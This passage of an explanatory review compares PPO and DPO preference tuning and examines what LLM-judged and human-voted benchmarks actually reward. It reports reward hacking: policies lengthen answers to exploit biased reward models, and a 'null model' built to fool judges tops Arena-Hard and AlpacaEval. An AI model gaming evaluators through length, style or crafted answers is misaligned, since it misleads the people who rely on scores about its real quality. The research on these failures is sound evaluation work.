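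Song and colleagues built a stricter example, in which the policy's implied scores for A and B must each be nearly correct, not just the difference between them. Even then, if both scores are 0.01 too low and β is 0.1, A and B have a combined probability of only 0.905, and C receives the other 0.095.

The assumption that C has zero reference probability matters more. A real language model gives every possible text some probability, so PPO could also move towards C. If C's reference probability were one in a billion and β were 0.1, PPO would make C as likely as A once the reward model scored C two points higher than A. PPO's protection therefore depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar answers. Song and colleagues accept this, and their proof in favour of reward-based training assumes that scores stay within fixed limits, which developers often enforce by clipping or normalising them.

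Many policies minimise the loss, and the theorem also doesn't show which of them DPO would reach. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) raises this doubt about the example by Song and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, one of them best for each prompt. They trained small neural networks on pairs that covered only some of the answers. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing answers, but the KL penalty restrained PPO, which learned the best policy. So the failure can happen in ordinary training, with several pairs and no zero probabilities, but a simulation with 64 prompt-answer combinations cannot show how often it happens in a language model.

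### Coverage

Song and colleagues generalised the three-answer example into a result about coverage, meaning how well the reference model's answers represent those another policy might give. They measured coverage by the largest value of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and answers. A large value means that the policy often gives answers the reference model almost never produces, so the preference data provide little guidance on them.

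Suppose a method's scores have an average squared error of ε on the reference model's answers. Song and colleagues proved that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C × √ε, where C limits the ratio of any possible policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. Without such a limit, DPO has no guarantee. For reward-based training, the limit only needs to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The requirements differ because PPO computes its KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty grows if the policy drifts towards unfamiliar text, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only on stored answers.

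The guarantee for reward-based training can still be loose. If scores lie between −R and R, the proof bounds the KL divergence by 2R/β. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the bound is 100, which allows very large changes.

To test the idea, Song and colleagues added to DPO a KL penalty on fresh answers. These answers don't have to be labelled, so the method, HyPO, needs no reward model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still scored below PPO results from earlier work, so drift seems to explain only part of PPO's advantage.

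Raising the probability of unseen answers can be correct. In another simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 answers by 16 shared features and collected preferences on only 50 of them. The best answer was among the other 50, and both DPO and a reward-based method made it more likely. When they removed the shared features, so that judgements on one answer carried no information about another, DPO raised the probability of unseen answers regardless of their quality. Language models share features between answers, which helps explain why DPO often works even when the preference data covers only some of them.

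### Fresh answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested the effect of online training by comparing offline and online versions with the same loss, IPO. The offline version trained on stored pairs of answers, and the online version trained on pairs the policy had just generated.

An 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of human judges, both to label the stored pairs and to determine the final win rates. The online version received its labels from a smaller preference model trained on those same pairs, so it had no extra information. On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open conversation), the online version reached a higher peak win rate. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, so a difference in drift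 cannot explain the whole gap.

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more answers | Save the online run's pairs, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The stored answers are poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
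| Offline policies rank answers less accurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
| The loss contrasts two answers | Imitate the better answer and ignore the other | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The most informative test shuffled the pairs saved from the online run. Offline training on these pairs in their original order would reproduce that run exactly, but training on them in shuffled order gave much worse results on most of the data, so the timing of each pair mattered as well as its content. A comparison seems most useful when it involves answers the policy is currently likely to give. Consistent with this, offline training did better when the SFT model had written at least one answer in each pair, even though the finished online policy wrote better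 answers.

Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies about half or less, yet the online policies wrote better answers. The offline policies had learned which stored answer was better without learning to write answers like it. This is possible because the loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely. In these runs, the probability of the chosen answers fell under both kinds of training, more sharply offline.

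The trial used mostly small models with a simulated judge and did not include PPO. Tang and colleagues do not conclude that offline methods will always do worse than online ones, since repeatedly refreshing the stored answers makes offline training effectively online.

### When judging is easier than writing

Fresh answers help even when their labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, which seems to contradict the argument from information theory. Swamy and colleagues looked for an explanation using the same Reddit summarisation task. They used DPO for both online and offline training, with the same settings and starting model. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst. Online training led by 10 to 12 percentage points. Nearly tripling the online training data by adding more prompts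 made almost no difference, so the number of fresh answers was not the cause.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to give the finished text one score, whereas a policy has to choose each word before the rest exists, so it must represent how every partial summary is likely to turn out. They compare this to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing the correct direction at every junction.

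If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the recorded choices but do not correspond to any simple rule. On this account, the two-stage method makes better use of the preference pairs but adds no information about people's preferences.

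Several results are consistent with this explanation. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did, although both started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best summary from a batch almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

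Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap would close if judging and writing were equally hard. When they limited summaries to two words, a round of online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. When they instead scored summaries by their overlap with a particular human-written text, online training brought no improvement. Judging a summary by that rule requires knowing the text, and anyone who knows the text can write a high-scoring summary by copying it.

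Two-word summaries may leave less room for any kind of improvement. The overlap test is more convincing because another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached a ceiling.

### Limited models and limited data

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, divide the gap into a part due to the limits of the models and a part due to the limits of the data. To study the first part, they assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and ask what happens when a model cannot represent what it needs to learn.

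| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | PPO and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | PPO does at least as well, and online DPO may not catch up |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well |
| No | No | Either can win; if both models have the same limits, PPO ties with offline DPO and online DPO can beat both |

Gopalan and colleagues give an example of a limited policy. Three answers have true scores of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and chooses the best, middle and worst answers with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. At the start θ is zero, so the answers are equally likely and the average score is 2.

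Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst answers. DPO fits them by raising θ, which also makes the best answer less likely. At β = 2, θ approaches 0.5, where the probabilities are 0.186, 0.507 and 0.307, and the average score falls to 1.88. With enough data, a reward model could learn all three scores from the same comparisons, and PPO would then lower θ and make the best answer more likely. DPO fails here even though no answer is missing, since the reference model gives each one a probability of a third. The conflict would be less severe in a real policy, which has billions of adjustable numbers but still cannot represent every possible distribution over texts.

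Shi and colleagues analyse the limited-data case using two-token answers. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its squared error on n comparisons shrinks in proportion to k × log(d)/n. DPO's policy must account for the likely second tokens when choosing the first, so its choice also depends on the other features, and its error shrinks only in proportion to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features affect the reward, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

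This result has limited practical relevance. The fast rate requires an estimator that searches over combinations of features, which quickly becomes infeasible. The proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only when n is at least roughly d², and in that range the guarantee for a practical estimator is weaker than d/n. The theorem therefore shows that a reward model could learn faster, but not that one trained in the usual way would.

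Experiments with a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, were consistent with the theory. Reward models outperformed DPO's implied rewards when training examples were scarce. Reward-based training beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, but lost to it when they restricted the reward model instead.

### Could DPO do as well with fresh answers?

If fresh answers are the main advantage, DPO can use them too. In the trial by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO roughly matched GRPO, and refreshing the answers only every ten steps lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by just 1.5 points under the GPT-4 Turbo judge. Offline DPO did far worse with the same reward model, so the reward model alone was not enough.

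But online DPO still needed that reward model, or a checking program, to label the policy's answers, so its success does not show that developers can do without one. HyPO uses fresh answers without labels, but it closed only part of the gap. The theoretical result in which online DPO beats PPO assumes that new labels come from the true preferences, which in practice would mean asking people again.

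Fresh answers do not always help, either. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice…?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on either stored answers or the model's own, using the same preference model to label both. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate after one round, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Stored answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
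| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | +0.2 | −1.6 |

After a first round of training on stored answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on its own answers and 3.0 from training on more stored ones. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own answers once they are good enough. This might help explain why the iterated DPO of Xu and colleagues failed on programming problems, where the starting model often wrote no correct solution to learn from.

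### What each explanation predicts for a benchmark

The explanations are compatible, but they predict different patterns in a comparison between PPO and offline DPO.

| Explanation | PPO's lead should grow when | PPO's lead should shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | Stored answers are unlike the policy's own | The starting model wrote the stored answers |
| Stale answers | Training takes the policy far from its starting point | DPO regularly receives new answers |
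| Judging is easier than writing | Answers are long and easy to check | Answers are short, or judging is as hard as writing |
| Limited models | The policy is too small for the task | The policy is larger, or the reward model is weak |
| Limited data | There are few preference pairs | There are many |

The explanation that training on fresh answers helps has the best support, from both Tang and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues. Poor coverage could explain why ordinary DPO collapsed when trained on stored programs. If judging answers is easier than writing them, that could explain why PPO beat DPO in Ivison and colleagues' trial on coding and reasoning but not on factual knowledge.

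Evidence on the effect of policy size is mixed. The gap narrowed with larger policies in Tang and colleagues' experiments but widened in Xu and colleagues' programming trial. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish with unlimited preference pairs, but it stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes they tried.

These explanations all concern how effectively a method optimises the preferences it receives. They are a reason to expect a higher score from a judge with similar preferences, but not greater honesty where the judge cannot check the facts. Rankings can also depend on when training stops. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, win rates under both online and offline training rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the SFT model, so either method could rank ahead if it were tested near its peak and the other well past it.

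## What do benchmarks scored by a language model reward?

Whether a higher score on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench means better answers depends on what the language model acting as judge rewards.

### How an answer becomes a score

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five, then took two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are technical problems.

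Testing a model on them takes five steps:

1. The model answers every prompt.
2. The judge, originally GPT-4 Turbo, receives a prompt and two unlabelled answers. One comes from the tested model and the other from a fixed baseline model, originally an early version of GPT-4.
3. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt, explains how the two answers compare and picks one of five verdicts, ranging from A being significantly better to B being significantly better.
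4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. This produces 1,000 verdicts per model.
5. A Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that underlies reward models, converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. Strong preferences count for more than slight ones.

The whole procedure cost about $20 per model in 2024. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler benchmark, AlpacaEval. Its judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model and does not write a verdict. The table compares both benchmarks with MT-Bench.

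| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 hard user requests | 805 ordinary instructions | 80 two-turn questions |
| Baseline | Early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | None |
| Judge's output | One of five verdicts | A probability | A grade from 1 to 10 |
| Order of the two answers | Both orders | Random | – |
| Final score | Win rate | Average probability | Average grade |

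Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give the judge model no answer key. A factual error lowers the score only if the judge notices it and gives it enough weight.

### Style and correctness

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the preferences of LLM judges match more concrete measures of alignment. It first compares how four leaderboards rated eight leading models. Two of the leaderboards, HELM and LiveBench, use questions with known answers.

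| Leaderboards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Arena-Hard tracked human votes fairly well (a correlation of 0.81) and the tests with known answers less well (0.40). But eight models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 1 for the first and roughly −0.4 to 0.9 for the second. A weak correlation also doesn't show which leaderboard is at fault, since tests with known answers don't measure how clearly a model explains things.

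Feuer and colleagues then asked a panel of four judges to score answers overall and on five criteria. The answers came from several versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and some other models. Across the tested models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. "Style" here meant varied, creative and conversational writing without formulaic lists.

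The near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style determines the verdict, because models that write better may also be correct more often, and a judge that likes an answer overall may rate it highly on everything. In 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, the ratings for style, correctness and completeness mostly rose and fell together. Safety ratings were almost unrelated to the others, and most models received nearly the same safety score. That is probably because Li and colleagues removed offensive content when they built Arena-Hard, so its prompts give models few chances to respond harmfully.

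Another experiment tested cause and effect by altering one model's answers. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers to be bland, concise or sarcastic without changing the facts. In a separate version, they changed one important fact in each answer.

| Version | Fall in Arena-Hard score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | 8% | Repetitive vocabulary |
| Wrong | 13% | One important fact |
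| Concise | 63% | Text cut as far as possible, with lists and code comments removed |
| Sarcastic | 96% | Whole answer rewritten to be rude and irritating |

With these losses, a model that started with a score of 40 would score about 35 if every answer contained a false statement, 15 if its answers were concise and less than 2 if they were sarcastic.

The alterations varied in size. In the example that Feuer and colleagues print, the original answer is a long plan for building a chatbot, and the wrong version includes one line saying that data should not be normalised, which a human reader could easily miss. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout, and most users would object to it too. The conciseness result is harder to defend because the judge was instructed not to favour longer responses, although some readers would want the deleted tips and comments. The judge was GPT-4o-mini,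 a cheaper model than the benchmark's standard judge. The experiment shows that this judge penalised one false statement lightly. Comparing its penalties with people's preferences would require human votes on the same altered answers.

Not every surface feature raised the score. Adding academic references to a model's answers cut the score by almost half, and the judge's comments often described the references as unnecessary.

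### What DPO changed

To measure substance separately, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests that have known answers and together contain more than 150,000 questions. It covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which they use to measure honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on three SFT datasets, then trained each resulting model with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives scores before and after DPO.

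| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

(Another table in the paper gives UltraChat an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 before DPO and a safety score of 46.8 after it, which would turn the small gain in safety into a loss.)

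With Magpie, DPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 22.8 points and safety by 5.0, but lowered world knowledge by 1.8. World knowledge fell in all three cases. The changes in instruction following are all within the margin of error, about 3.5 points either way for each score. The sizes of the Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench changes are not directly comparable, because Arena-Hard reports a win rate against GPT-4 and SOS-Bench reports mostly a share of correct answers.

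Comparing the models' rankings avoids that problem. Before DPO, the model trained on Magpie scored four times as high on Arena-Hard as the model trained on Tülu 2, but it did worse on all three parts of SOS-Bench (knowledge, instruction following and safety).

The choice of preference-tuning method produced a similar conflict. Feuer and colleagues trained the UltraChat model with five methods, listed here from lowest to highest Arena-Hard score. RDPO is a variant of DPO.

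| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

IPO came first on Arena-Hard and safety but last on world knowledge and instruction following, where ORPO came first. But ORPO had by far the lowest safety score. The five methods' world knowledge ranking is the reverse of their Arena-Hard ranking, except that KTO and ORPO swap places.

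These results show that a ranking of tuning methods can reverse when a test with known answers replaces an LLM judge. The evidence comes from one judge benchmark and mostly from models with 8 billion parameters. All five methods are reward-free, so the results cannot show whether reward-based methods do better or worse.

SOS-Bench is also an imperfect measure of alignment. Its world-knowledge tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, but not whether it admits uncertainty or says what it has reason to believe. A model could therefore lose knowledge without becoming less honest. One of the safety tests, WMDP, contains questions about hazardous science and counts wrong answers as safe, so forgetting facts can raise a model's safety score. The paper supports the claim that Arena-Hard scores often rise without gains in knowledge or instruction following, but it provides little evidence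 about honesty.

### Length

Longer answers tend to win. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

Preference tuning can exploit this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, StackExchange contains votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations. PPO made answers longer on all three. They then compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after PPO, to see how much of the improvement remained once length was controlled for. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates are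 against the SFT model.

| Dataset | Length in tokens, before → after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| StackExchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length produced nearly the same win rates as a reward model trained on preferences. The language models used as judges may score long answers higher, but that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-only models. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented empty repetition, so the policy learned to write longer answers by being more descriptive.

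They traced most of the bias to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT training pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so it had apparently learned little from those pairs besides length.

Reward-free training can acquire the same bias, because it uses the same kinds of pairs. If the chosen answers are longer on average, DPO can reduce its loss by making long answers more likely. Feuer and colleagues describe the DPO-tuned Magpie model as verbose and "blandly polite", and suggest this style helps explain how an 8-billion-parameter model scored above a version of GPT-4.

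But DPO does not always lengthen answers. In the second NVIDIA trial, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, models trained with all three versions of DPO wrote shorter answers than the model they started from, while those trained with PPO and REINFORCE wrote longer ones. The six models rank in the same order by average length as by Arena-Hard score. Length may therefore account for part of the reward-based methods' lead. It probably does not account for all of REINFORCE's 26-point advantage over PPO, since Li and colleagues gained only 9 points by asking a model of the same type and size, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for more detail.

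### Correcting for length and formatting

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction, now the standard AlpacaEval score. They fit a formula to the judge's past verdicts that predicts the probability of the judge preferring the tested model m to the baseline b on prompt x:

P(m preferred) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects verdicts for this model. Because tanh levels off for large values, making a very long answer even longer has little effect. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for the baseline model. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero and average the predicted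 probabilities over all 805 prompts.

Suppose two models are equally good on every prompt, φ is 1, and the tested model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the ordinary win rate is σ(0.76), or 68%. Removing the length term gives a win rate of σ(0), or 50%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Many proprietary models moved up the leaderboard, while the models that dropped furthest were open models that had gone through preference tuning. This suggests that some of their earlier success against proprietary models came from writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues do not compare DPO with PPO here.

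The correction for length is incomplete. The corrected win rate of an older version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8% depending on how much detail the prompt requested. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the corrected win rate of a DPO-trained model varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length its makers asked for. The correction may also remove too much, since longer answers sometimes contain information that users want.

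Li and colleagues extended the method to formatting with style control, which adds terms for Markdown headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its ordinary Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with style control the detailed version scored 39.8, below the standard version's 41.7. Asking for more Markdown barely changed the ordinary score but lowered the style-controlled score to 34.9, so the adjustment may penalise formatting too heavily. Style control also covers only features that a program can count, so it would not remove the effect of a friendly tone or a confident manner.

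### A model that ignores the question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model must give useful answers to score highly. They submitted a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
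| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control raised the null model's win rate on AlpacaEval above the uncorrected 76.9%. The model's answer was short, and by the formula's estimate a longer one would have done even better.

A valid measure of answer quality should give such a model a score near zero, so the result shows that a high score alone doesn't prove quality, even with length control. The scores of ordinary models aren't necessarily as wrong, because Zheng and colleagues designed the answer specifically to fool the judge, and simpler constant answers won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Anyone who read the null model's output would immediately notice that something was wrong. A tuned model that has picked up a judge's milder biases is harder to detect because it still answers the question.

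### The case for LLM judges

Supporters of these benchmarks argue that they predict human preferences at a small fraction of the cost of collecting votes. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's. The paper's headline figure of 98.6% applies only when style control is applied to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes. Arena-Hard also separated 87% of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 23% for MT-Bench. That separation matters to researchers who must choose between several versions of a model every week and cannot wait for thousands of votes.

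However, the correlation with human rankings depended heavily on the judge. It fell to 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3, and rose to 0.97 when Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

High correlations are also easier to achieve when some models are much better than others. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 20 strong models of more similar quality. General-purpose judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.78 with the human ranking, with intervals as wide as 0.28 to 0.87. On individual comparisons, agreement with human voters was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of this comes from disagreement among people. When the researchers judged 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa with the original voters was only 0.2.

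An LLM judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for human votes when a researcher wants to predict which of two quite different models people will prefer. Agreement with votes is weaker evidence of honesty or safety, because voters can also reward length and confident mistakes.

### Have stronger judges fixed the problem?

The judges in the 2024 experiments are now old, and newer ones are much better at recognising correct answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. JudgeBench tests whether a judge picks the objectively correct answer, while their MT-Bench test measures agreement with human experts' preferences. The figures below exclude ties.

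| Judge | Released | Agreement with correct answer, JudgeBench | Agreement with people, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |

Agreement with people barely changed while accuracy rose by up to 30 points, so a 2026 judge is much more likely to notice a factual error. But the judge in Feuer and colleagues' experiment also had to weigh errors against tone and length, and JudgeBench does not measure that trade-off.

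*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) likewise finds that modern judges classify answers accurately, averaging 96.5% across 60 designs. But their leniency on borderline answers ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for another. Increasing the judges' reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency, so more reasoning may not correct what a judge rewards.

Formatting still influenced judges released in 2025. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five judges compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

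| Judge | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the five judges, had the smallest bias. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to measure human taste precisely, but the newer judges chose Markdown much more often than the people did. On this evidence, a stronger judge is not necessarily less sensitive to style.

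The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges. This was as true of models from 2024 as of those from 2026, so improvements in the models don't explain it. Soumik compared short answers with versions of the same content padded to nearly three times the length. The two Gemini models and Llama favoured the padded version, Claude slightly favoured the short one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The padding test may have found a bias that the correlation did not because answers that different models write to the same prompt differ in much more than length. All five of Soumik's judges usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off, so they were not judging by length alone.

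None of this work repeats Feuer and colleagues' altered-answer test with a 2026 judge. In the closest experiment, reported in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) changed the judge's instructions rather than the answers. She used Arena-Hard 2.0, which has new prompts on coding and mathematics, a stronger baseline model and style control in its official configuration. She had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under the standard instructions and under instructions that put accuracy ahead of helpfulness.

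Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the overall score by half a point, well within the margin of error, but changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 26.9% of prompts. Most of that was noise, because rerunning the standard instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes. The overall score may have barely changed because the judge already prioritized accuracy on technical problems, or because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Yorke tested only one pair of models, which is too few to distinguish these explanations.

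Her repeated runs also show that a small lead means little. Under identical instructions, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several other models scored within about two points of it. Many published differences between tuning methods are about two points or less.

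## Do leaderboards built on human votes do better?

The main defence of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard is that their rankings resemble that of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by human votes. The strength of this defence depends on what those votes measure and how the site turns them into a ranking.

### How votes become a score

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that its authors opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, calls a tie, marks both as bad, or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes.

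Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead fits the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score s for each model. On the published scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

Leaving ties aside, a model with a 10-point lead over another wins about 51% of the votes between them, rising to about 57% with a 50-point lead and 64% with a 100-point lead. The calculation gives extra weight to pairs that the site rarely shows, so that every pair of models counts equally. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with similar scores can share a rank.

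Chiang and colleagues argue that fixed tests with answer keys leave out open-ended requests, and that the tests' questions can leak into training data. Arena's prompts keep changing and come from the same people who judge the answers. To check the votes, the researchers took 160 comparisons from each of two pairings of models and had Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judge the same answers blind while looking up facts. Arena voters agreed with an individual expert 73% to 83% of the time, and the two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%.

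That is fairly close, and it helped make Arena the ranking that automatic benchmarks tried to reproduce. But Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model in both pairings, still won among visitors, but its win rate was 6 to 13 points lower than among the experts, apparently because some visitors didn't notice when the weaker model was wrong. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't cover safety.

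### What a model learns from the votes

Ivison and colleagues used Arena votes as training data, which gives some idea of what voters prefer. They started from the Tülu 2 SFT model and ran DPO separately on 20,465 votes released in 2023 and 34,269 votes released in 2024.

| Category | SFT model | DPO on 2023 votes | DPO on 2024 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 91.8 | 67.3 | 58.1 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
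| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.7 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 37.7 |

The safety score averages two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts written to provoke hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts how often the model produces it. XSTest mixes 200 requests that a model should refuse with 250 that only sound dangerous, and measures how accurately the model tells them apart. A lower average could mean more hateful text, fewer refusals of harmful requests or more refusals of harmless ones. A model that never wrote anything hateful but refused almost nothing would score only a little above 50.

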